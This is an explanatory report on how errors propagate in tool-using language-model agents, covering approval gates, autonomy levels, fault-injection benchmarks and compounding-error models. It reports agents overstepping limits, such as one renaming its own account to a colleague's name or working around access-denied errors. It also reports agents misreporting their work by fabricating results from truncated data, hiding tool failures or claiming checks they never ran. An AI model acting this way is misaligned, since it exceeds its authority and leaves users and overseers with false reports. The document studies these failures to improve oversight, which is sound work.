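# How failures spread and are caught in supervised tool-using language models and in autonomous agent loops

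## What separates supervised tool use from an autonomous loop

A large language model is a program that produces text. It cannot open a file, send a message or pay an invoice on its own. Developers give it those abilities by connecting it to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company database. A tool is ordinary software that runs when the model produces a request in an agreed format. People usually call the model together with the software around it an AI agent.

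In supervised tool use, a person, another model or a fixed rule can check an action before it takes effect. In an autonomous loop, the model acts, reads the result and acts again until it stops, with no outside check on each action. A supervisor can refuse a wrong command before it runs, while an unsupervised agent runs it and bases its next steps on the result. Whoever sets up an agent can also choose an arrangement between these two and, for example, require approval for network requests but not for file edits.

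### From one tool call to a loop

A tool call is a model's structured request to run outside software, which returns its result to the model as text or data. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, builds the model's context, runs its tool calls and decides when it stops. It first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The list gives each tool's name, description and arguments. The command-line tool's arguments include the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a message for the user or a tool call.

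In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model first outputs a request that names the command-line tool and gives a command to print the file. Nothing has run on the user's computer yet, so a check can happen at this point. If nothing intervenes, the harness runs the command, adds the request and the command's output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model may then make another request, perhaps to edit the file, or write a closing message.

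The agent loop repeats these steps, and one user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and the harness then returns control to the user. Nothing in this basic loop checks the message against what is on the disk, so the run ends the same way whether or not the message is true.

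Tools can also fail loudly or quietly. A loud failure returns an explicit error, such as a message that a file does not exist. A quiet failure returns a plausible but wrong or incomplete result, such as an outdated copy of the file, and the loop does not register it as a failure. Because Codex resends the whole conversation at every step, a wrong result stays in the model's input for the steps that follow. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may still contain the mistake. The full sequence of a run's actions and observations is called its trajectory.

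### Where a check can sit

An approval gate pauses a run until a person or program allows the next action. The strictest arrangement puts a gate before every action. A looser one gates only selected actions, such as payments or deletions. In a still looser one, a person watches the run and can interrupt it, though an action may take effect before they react. In the loosest, someone reviews the record after the run has finished. A monitor is a model or program that watches a run and can warn, correct or stop the agent. It can do much of the person's work in any of these arrangements.

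The coding agent Claude Code offers several of these arrangements in one product. Its maker's documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, sets them out:

- In Manual mode, the software stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.
- In acceptEdits mode, it edits, moves and deletes files inside the working folder without asking, for users who would rather review the changes afterwards.
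- In plan mode, the agent researches and proposes changes, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source files until the user approves the plan.
- In auto mode, a second model reviews actions before they run, and blocks those that go beyond the request or appear to follow from hostile content the agent has read.
- A further mode, bypassPermissions, drops nearly all of the checks.

Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default. If a developer runs the same agent from a script without setting a mode, it starts in Manual mode and refuses any call that needs approval, unless a rule or a program supplied by the developer approves it. Supervision also varies within a single session. In auto mode, some actions skip review, the second model judges others, and a person decides on those the user has put under an "ask" rule. "Deny" rules block actions in every mode.

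The order of the checks matters as much as their number. Anthropic's documentation says that in programs developers build on the agent, the permission mode comes before the developer's own approval function, so a permissive mode can approve a call without that function running. Checks can also fail. If the server that reviews actions in auto mode returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

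### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The user is whoever issued the request, and may be another AI agent.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct all the work; the agent acts only when called on, or after the user approves a suggestion |
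| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan and the agent's output, and take over its work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Comment, pause the run and request changes, possibly with no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Resolve blockers, supply passwords and sign off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

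To show that the level of autonomy is a choice, Feng and colleagues change only the user's role and keep the model, tools, environment and request the same. The request is for research on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the level 2 agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. The level 4 agent asks for passwords where it finds login screens and otherwise ignores articles it cannot open. The level 5 agent has nobody to ask, so it keeps trying solutions or changes its approach to avoid the obstacle. The user's role therefore affects whether anyone learns that a source is missing while the work is still going on.

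"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple task. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which the available tools can widen or restrict. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

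In Claude Code, a user can change the agent's autonomy by switching modes mid-session while the model stays the same. Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when it is measured. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the user gives increasing help until the agent passes a success threshold, and the agent's level depends on how much help it needed. A better model could therefore earn a higher level with no change in the agent's design. For tracing a failure, it is more useful to define autonomy by the agent's design, because the design determines who could have refused the action.

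Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, object to placing agents on a single ladder at all. They think it hides the variables that matter most for usefulness and risk. They separate the model, the harness, the environment and the person or institution that delegates the task, and then ask three questions about the whole:

- How much authority does the system have? It may only recommend, take reversible actions under approval, or act directly.
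- How long do its objectives, memory and credentials persist?
- How directly do its actions affect the world outside?

The objection has force because two level 5 agents can pose very different risks if one works in a simulation that its owner can reset and the other has the password to a bank account. Feng and colleagues partly allow for this when they write that a closed environment may justify a level 5 agent whose risks would otherwise outweigh its benefits. Zhu and Cai add that having a takeover button available does not prove that control is effective. The button helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time, and experiments are needed to measure how often people do.

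### Faults, errors and failures

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the vocabulary of dependable computing to agents. A fault is the cause of a problem, an error is the incorrect state it produces, and a failure is the breach of the task or its rules that may follow. An agent that sends a malformed tool call, reads the error message and corrects the call has recovered from an error, which need not lead to a failure. An unauthorized disclosure of data is a failure regardless of the final answer.

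Wang and colleagues write a task as $S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$. Here $G$ is the outcome the user wants, $I$ the conditions that must stay true throughout, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of authorized actions, and $B$ the budget of time and other resources. A run passes through states $x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_T$, and the agent takes an action $a_t$ at each step. Three different verdicts are then possible:

- **Completion** means that $G(x_T)$ holds: the final state is the one the user wanted.
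- **Policy-compliant completion** also requires $a_t \in \mathcal{A}$ at every step, and that the conditions in $I$ hold wherever they apply.
- **Safe termination** means that the agent stops without the outcome in a way the task permits, for example by declining to go on or by handing the problem to a person.

A reviewer can judge a run by its final state alone or by its whole trajectory. If an agent deletes a colleague's file while producing a correct report, a reviewer who reads only the report will pass the run.

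Failed runs also differ in what the agent claims. A fabrication is a wrong or unsupported result that the agent states as fact. An honest failure is a run in which the agent does not complete the task and does not claim a result it lacks. Safe degradation is a loss of performance under faults without false claims, unauthorized actions or lasting damage. Whether supervised tool use or an autonomous loop comes closer to safe degradation is an empirical question.

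### The agent that renamed its own account

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) simulates a software company with a code server, shared files and a staff chat. Language models play the agent's colleagues, each with a name and a job. The researchers gave agents 175 tasks, written so that a human worker would need no further instructions from the user. The simulated colleagues can answer questions, but nobody approves the agent's actions, so these runs are close to level 5.

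Wang and colleagues describe one agent run, based on its released log. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes without the repository being copied or the account name being restored. Of the agent's 98 actions, only the rename and the message changed anything outside the agent.

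Xu and colleagues briefly describe what appears to be the same run, but write that the agent renamed "another user". Wang and colleagues' version is probably more exact, since they analyse the log itself. In both accounts, the agent changed an identity record that the task did not authorise it to change.

The fault was the agent's decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. This led to two errors, a false name in a shared system and a false premise in the agent's own context that the question had reached Alex. The agent then failed in two ways, because it did not start the server and it went beyond its authorized actions. It also did not stop safely, which it could have done by ending the run early and reporting that it could not find Alex Turner.

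A check could have stopped the run at five points.

| Point in the run | Check that could have stopped it | Left to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works from an administrator account | An account without the right to edit users | Nothing |
| It requests the rename | An approval gate, or a fixed rule against changes to user records | Nothing |
| It addresses the question to the wrong colleague | A gate or monitor that compares the recipient with the person the task names | The false account name |
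| It begins to wait | A monitor that looks in the chat for a message to Alex, or a limit on turns without progress | The false name and a stray message |
| The run ends | A review of the log and the chat's user list | The same, after 22 minutes of lost work |

These opportunities are inferred from a log, and nobody has rerun the task with the checks in place. Wang and colleagues give the same caution about their own judgments of which controls would have reached a fault.

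The rename is the easiest of the five to catch. Even an approver who knows only that the task is to ask Alex Turner a question can see that a request to change an account's name to "Alex Turner" looks wrong. A gate on selected actions would have caught the rename only if its designer had listed changes to user records, and Feng and colleagues warn that reliably determining which actions are consequential may be hard. The message is harder to catch because writing to colleagues is part of the job. By then the chat also contained an account named Alex Turner, so a rule that only checked whether such a person existed would have let the message through.

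Once the waiting began, the agent's reports were of little use to a supervisor because they repeated the false premise. Wang and colleagues find two observations in the log that showed evidence of the mistake, and no sign that the agent detected or responded to it. A useful monitor would have had to read those observations or look at the chat directly.

Later repair would have been only partial. Checkpoint and restore, which means saving the agent's state and returning to it after something goes wrong, would have removed the false premise from the agent's context but left the false name on the chat server. An administrator could change the name back by hand. The message was an irreversible action, meaning that restoring the agent's own state cannot undo its effect. Xu and colleagues can clear both changes by resetting their simulated company to its original data, but in a real company a colleague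 would still have received a confusing message meant for someone else.

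## How a faulty tool result becomes a false answer

In the Alex Turner run, the agent created the false premise itself when it renamed an account, but a tool can also supply one. It may return an outdated figure or half of a table, or report that it saved a change it never made. The model then either checks the result or builds on it. Researchers use fault injection, a method from software testing, to study how models respond. They break a tool call on purpose and record what happens next.

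### A total computed from half a table

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) describe an agent that had to add up the revenue in a table. The tool returned only half the rows and no error. The agent answered "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the true total was $48,750.

Suppose the table had six rows, with revenues of $12,000, $11,500, $8,500, $7,250, $5,500 and $4,000. (These rows are made up, but they fit both totals.) The run would then go like this:

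1. The agent asks for every row.
2. The tool returns the first three rows and reports success.
3. The agent adds 12,000, 11,500 and 8,500 and gets 32,000, which is correct arithmetic.
4. The agent presents 32,000 as the total for all rows. The missing rows hold $16,750, about a third of the true total.

Every number in the sum comes from a tool, but nothing supports the claim that the sum covers all rows. A separate request for the number of rows would have exposed the gap. An approval gate probably would not have, because reading a table and adding numbers are harmless actions that most approvers would allow. To catch the error, a supervisor would have to check the result and have some idea of how long the table should be.

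Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives it, without retrying the call or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on that data.

### Nine kinds of fault in a real file system

To measure how often this happens, Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment called RetryRealistic. It has real files with real access permissions, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Agents had eight tools and 30 tasks, and the minimum number of tool calls needed ranged from two to seven, depending on the task. Every task had a known right answer and an alternative route to it.

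The researchers injected nine kinds of fault, each on the first tool call that matched a preset target. A timeout, a network error or a locked database cleared on about half of the retries. Persistent faults, such as denied permission or truncated data, recurred on every retry, so the agent had to find another way to get the data or report that it was unavailable.

Four models, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), worked through the tasks with a limit of 20 steps. The baseline runs had no outside check. This produced 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the correct one. When two other models graded a sample of the same runs, they agreed on 94% of them.

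| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers at nearly the same rate, but about half of Haiku's unsuccessful runs ended in a false answer, compared with about one in six of DeepSeek's.

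The type of fault also made a large difference:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
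| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Agents gave the fewest correct answers when they were denied permission, but they usually admitted the failure. When they received partial data, they answered correctly far more often but also fabricated far more often. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault determines the kind of failure more than the model does. In their analysis, fault type accounts for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%. Both shares are small, and the ratio could change with a different set of models. The difference between faults also depends heavily on partial data, since malformed output led to fabrication about as often as denied permission did.

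The 38.3% figure is probably too low for agents that received truncated data. The partial-data fault fired in 307 runs, but in 84 of them it changed nothing, for example because the tool had returned only a single row. But some of the fabrications may be mistakes the agents would also have made with working tools. The researchers ran the tasks without faults too, but their outcome tables cover only the faulted runs.

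### Changing only the returned content

Because faults differ in more than the content they return, Kaynar and colleagues ran a more controlled test on 27 tasks with the same four models. They varied only the returned content and kept the tool, the point of injection and the persistence of the fault the same.

| Returned content | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
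| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| A message that the data is unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

This is the paper's best evidence that plausible content causes fabrication. Honest failures hardly changed across the three conditions. When the tool plainly refused, more agents found the right answer another way and fewer gave a false one. The partial data seems to have led to false answers by removing the agents' reason to look elsewhere.

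The size of the effect depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal. For the smaller Llama, the figures were 37% and 33%, so most of its fabrications probably had a cause other than the partial data.

Agents recovered much less often from the operating system's own permission errors, because the baseline setup stopped them from changing the permissions on a blocked file. Without that restriction, DeepSeek-V4 answered 81.9% of those tasks correctly, up from 9.7%, while the smaller Llama answered only 4.2% correctly, up from zero.

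Kaynar and colleagues count such a workaround as a recovery, but in a real company it might exceed the agent's authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's newest flagship model, describes a test that counts workarounds as failures. The model meets a barrier in a simulated workplace, such as an access-denied error, and fails if it looks for a way around it. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%.

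### Retries, written reasoning and a request for honesty

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that retried a failing call more often were less likely to fabricate, even though failed retries use up an agent's steps. With persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried it three or more times. The latter group failed honestly in 82.2% of runs.

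That does not mean retrying prevents fabrication. A truncated result produces no visible error, so runs with this fault, the most misleading one, always count as low-retry. The researchers therefore also counted how often agents repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating it more often helps. When the tool denied permission or demanded a login, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. The counts are good evidence against the pressure theory, but little evidence about whether retrying prevents fabrication.

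Written reasoning made more difference. When the agents had to output actions directly, without chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before acting), fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. Correct answers stayed at about 45%, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures. Reasoning apparently helped these agents more with withholding bad answers than with finding correct ones.

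They also added an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. The instruction cut overall fabrication to 13.7% while barely reducing correct answers. Most of the gain came from faults with an explicit error. After denied permission, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%, but with partial data it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats half a table as the whole has no indication that the instruction applies. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor also had trouble with truncated data.

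### How often agents question a wrong value

A final answer does not show whether the agent missed the problem or saw it and answered anyway. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) directly measured how agents react to faults, using 24 tasks from a public tool-calling test with simulated environments such as a file system, a trading service and a travel booking site. In each trial with a fault, one fault occurred once and all later calls worked normally.

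Three of the faults he introduced made the call fail visibly: a timeout, a missing tool, and a rejection as if a parameter had been renamed. The fourth let the call succeed but altered the result. It might shift a number by 20 to 60%, drop an item from a list or replace a field. A judge model, which didn't know whether there had been a fault, then read the tool call, the result and the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its verdicts matched a human coder's in 85.9% of the trials that both coded.

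| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loud fault | 91.3% | 88.3 to 94.1% |
| Quiet fault | 58.8% | 45.7 to 71.2% |
| No fault, and the call succeeded | 26.8% | 17.8 to 36.5% |

Scores for the three loud faults were within a point of each other, even though the faults call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content a tool returns.

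The no-fault condition matters because agents sometimes complain about good results. Without it, a reader might take 58.8% to mean that agents detect most wrong values. Suppose an agent raises a false alarm at rate $b$ whether or not there is a fault, and really detects the fault at rate $d$. The rate that the judge observes is then

$$r = d + (1-d)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{r-b}{1-b}.$$

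With $b = 0.268$, the estimated rate of real detection is about 88% for loud faults and 44% for quiet ones. Kraishan does not make this correction, and it assumes that false alarms are independent of real detection, but it suggests that agents may miss more than half of the altered values.

Kraishan also tried to fix this on one pair of models by adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. The detection rate for quiet faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%, a difference well within chance.

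### When the contrary evidence arrives

A faulty result can contain evidence of the fault even when the tool reports no error. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) asked five agents for the current population of India, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, labeled with its year. Three agents presented that figure as current, and the other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

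The case fits Mazumder and Lia's wider results. They tested DeepSeek, Llama, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini on 120 scenarios, ten for each type of fault. Gemini ran in two harnesses and got the same total score in both. The agents averaged 8.6 to 10 passes out of ten for timeouts, API errors, denied permission and changed field names, but 4.2 to 5.2 for stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and advise treating those findings as a hypothesis.

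In other cases the agent sees evidence of the fault only if it looks for it. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated airline tool that reports success without changing the reservation. An agent might falsely tell the customer that the flight has been changed before it reads the reservation, or after reading that the reservation is unchanged. A test that looks only at the claim scores both cases the same, although only in the second did the agent have the evidence before it made the claim.

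He et al. separate these cases by time. $T_S$ is the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact, and $T_E$ is the step at which its context contains enough contrary evidence.

- If $T_E < T_S$, the agent had the evidence before it used the fact.
- If $T_S < T_E < \infty$, the evidence came too late for that first use.
- If $T_E = \infty$, no such evidence appeared during the run.

Across 1,191 faulted trials with five agent setups, there were 44 in which the agent relied on the false information and sufficient contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the false information in 17 of these trials and afterward in 27. These numbers are small, but they affect the choice of remedy. Requiring the agent to reread a record before reporting a change would have revealed the evidence earlier in some of the 27 late cases. In the other 17, the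 agent already had the evidence, so rereading would have added little.

Kaynar and colleagues' definition of silent ingestion covers both situations. When an agent adds up half a table, its context may contain nothing that contradicts the sum, so the failure may be that it didn't look for the rest of the table.

### Reasoning models comment less and change course more

Removing written reasoning increased fabrication, so models trained to reason at length might handle faults better. Kraishan compared three such models with ordinary models from the same families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. He matched them on task, fault and repetition, which gave 450 pairs.

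The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often, and they made a different call after the faulty one 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.512). The gap in detecting faults was clearest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, and was not significant for DeepSeek alone.

These findings do not directly contradict those of Kaynar and colleagues, who removed written reasoning from the same models and graded final answers. Kraishan compared differently trained models and judged their comments on a tool result. An agent that notices a problem but doesn't mention it is scored as having missed it, which could lower the score of a model that does most of its thinking before it writes a message. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Three pairs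 of models are too few to show whether reasoning models in general are worse at catching faulty tool results, but they do not support choosing a reasoning model for safety when tools fail.

The null result on recovery also needs care, because even two fault-free runs by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Kraishan counts a run as recovered if it leaves the environment in the same final state as a fault-free run by the same model. Recovery was close to that 63.3% baseline after a timeout (59.6%), a renamed parameter (59.2%) and an altered value (60.4%). Only a missing tool clearly reduced it, to 39.9%.

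Quiet faults look almost harmless by this measure because it doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. An agent that reads a wrong account balance and reports it does not change the account. When a task just asks for information, such as the revenue total, the only failure is the false report.

Agents that treated the faulty result as a problem recovered in 55.6% of trials, and those that did not recovered in 55.7%. When Kraishan compared faults of the same type, detection was associated with better recovery, but the association weakened after also accounting for which model the agent used. A supervisor should not assume that an agent that flags a fault will deal with it.

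### Faults at different stages of a call

Tool results are only one place where a fault can enter. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) injected faults at four points in a single tool call and ran 15,456 trials on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Flash, and Qwen Plus. Without faults, the models succeeded 97.9% of the time on average.

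| Where the fault enters | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | An unfamiliar name or a vaguer description | 91.8% |
| User's request | A distracting detail or conflicting instructions | 77.3% |
| Execution | A timeout or conflicting attempts | 68.8% |
| Returned output | Missing fields, stale values or competing results | 45.5% |

Every model did worst on faults in the returned output, and none reached 60% on them. These failures almost always began at the output stage, but Zheng and colleagues traced 63.8% of the failures involving execution faults to an earlier mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool.

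Problems with the tool list were also easier to fix than confusing requests. On 30 tasks with altered tool names and descriptions, adding explicit aliases raised GPT-5.4 mini's successes from 21 to 30. On 30 tasks with a confusing request, telling the model to reason carefully about the call's arguments left its successes at 21, because many of the failures began when it chose the wrong tool.

Models did worst when evidence was missing from the tool's output, with average success falling to 14.2%. Some of these tasks may have been impossible. Zheng and colleagues had a person examine 60 of the damaged results, and that person could recover at least part of the answer in 68.3% of them, but in only 35% of the most heavily damaged cases. The best model succeeded in 27.8% of the missing-evidence trials. This figure is not directly comparable with the person's 68.3%, because the human check gave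 credit for partial answers and the models had to produce the whole expected result.

The benchmark counted only the expected result as success, so an agent that correctly said the evidence was missing would still have failed. Low scores therefore show that damaged output is hard to use, but not how often it leads to a false claim. Measuring that requires a study like the one by Kaynar and colleagues.

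Zheng and colleagues also tested five combinations of two faults. At medium severity, average success was 44.8%, compared with 62.1% when only the harder fault of each pair was present. Success fell most when competing results in the output were combined with an earlier source of confusion, such as similar tools or a contradictory request. Tests that inject one fault at a time may therefore underestimate failures in systems with several minor faults.

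### Results on stronger models

The agents in the fabrication study were mostly small or older models, so their rates may not apply to the best systems of autumn 2026. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, on 400 tasks they built from simulated tools. Each task ran once with working tools and once with each of four faults: an explicit error or a plausible wrong output, each occurring either once or permanently. They repeated the faulted runs with a prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover.

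The table gives task success for two of the models:

| Model and prompt | Working tools | Error, once | Error, permanent | Wrong output, once | Wrong output, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.00% | 49.00% | 27.00% | 5.75% | 6.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.25% | 75.50% | 39.50% | 27.75% | 25.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, standard | 71.25% | 59.75% | 30.00% | 6.75% | 9.00% |
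| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, warned | 68.75% | 65.25% | 42.50% | 43.25% | 34.00% |

Without a warning, a single wrong output cut success from above 70% to below 7% for both models. The warning helped a great deal, unlike Kraishan's request to check each result. It may have worked better because it was more specific, naming the danger and suggesting what to do, or because the models were stronger, but the two studies don't show how much each mattered. Even with the warning, recovery across all nine models was on average 37 percentage points lower for wrong outputs than for explicit errors.

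Zhu and colleagues also compared six models with published weights. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in success with working tools, but only 4.88 points in recovery from faults. This trend is rough because it comes from only six models, which also differ in their training, but it suggests that a higher score on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to behaviour under faults.

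*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) covers 11 models and 200 tasks that agents could not complete as asked because of obstacles such as broken tools and unsuitable sources. The agents typically guessed results, ran unsupported simulations or substituted another source without telling the user. The paper calls this deception, a word that fits an agent that hides a tool failure it has seen better than one that has mistaken half a table for the whole. The difference matters for prevention because an instruction to be honest can affect an agent that knows it lacks the data.

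OpenAI reports progress on this narrower problem with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In one test, the model is given a task that would normally need a web search while the search tool is unavailable, and OpenAI measures how often the final message doesn't disclose this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as a claim to have run a check that it had not run, Sol's rate was four times Astra's. OpenAI ran both tests itself, without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour. The ratios don't show how often Astra still misreports its work, and neither test covers a working tool that returns a wrong or truncated result.

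## How errors add up over many steps

A single wrong tool result can spoil a task of three or four steps, as the half-read revenue table did. An agent that works for hundreds of steps has many more chances to go wrong, so it may fail often even if each step is reliable. Its chance of success falls faster when fewer errors are corrected along the way, or when one error makes the next more likely.

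### Independent errors, with and without a check

Suppose an agent makes an error with probability $e$ at each step, regardless of what happened earlier. The probability that a run of $n$ steps contains no error is

$$P = (1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the run length $H_s$ at which an agent with step accuracy $p$ still has a chance $s$ of making no mistake:

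$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy makes the run ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests made of short tasks hide this kind of progress.

A check has a similar effect. If it catches and repairs a share $c$ of the errors, only $e(1-c)$ remain at each step, and the formula becomes

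$$P = \bigl(1-e(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1%, it gives these chances of finishing with no unrepaired error:

| Share of errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 98% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 95% | 78% |

Repairing 80% of errors lets the agent work five times as long for the same chance of success.

The formula assumes that the check has the same chance of catching an error at every step, acts before the agent builds on the wrong result, and repairs the damage completely. Real catch rates vary with the type of error. In Kraishan's experiments, agents treated loud faults as a problem far more often than quiet ones. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the check with the 80% catch rate also makes one in 200 correct steps wrong, the chance of success over 100 steps drops from 82% to about 50%, because correct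 steps are so much more common than errors.

The formula overstates the chance of failure in one respect, because it counts every unrepaired error as a failure. An agent may print the wrong file, waste a step and still complete the task.

### The half-life model

It is hard to say what counts as a step in a real task, so METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses human working time instead. It gives agents a set of mostly software and research tasks, measures or estimates how long each takes a person, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to that time. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success in half of attempts, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the predicted rate is four in five.

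Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $t$ is the task's length in human time and $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

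The model has only one free number per agent, so it makes a prediction that METR's data can test. The 80% horizon must be a fixed share of the 50% horizon:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

By the same reasoning, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Ord took the model's fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which one failure ruins the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. But METR's scores record only whether the agent passed the task, so they don't show whether errors were rare or were frequent but often repaired. For example, an agent with a 2% error rate that repairs half its errors has the same half-life as one with a 1% error rate that repairs none.

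The prediction was fairly close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's original study. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord also drew half-life curves for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, but he didn't compare them formally.

### The gap for Claude Opus 4.5

The half-life model did much worse with Claude Opus 4.5. On the original suite of 170 tasks, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a measured 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, the half-life model predicts a failure rate of about 6%, but METR's curve puts it at 20%.

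Uncertainty about the 50% horizon may explain some of the gap. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours for that figure. The lower end would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the measured value. In a separate note on the method's limits, a researcher at METR (2026) says they have no idea whether the true 50% horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Even 3.5 hours would predict an 80% horizon of 68 minutes, so this uncertainty could explain the whole gap only if the true 50% horizon were near the bottom of its range.

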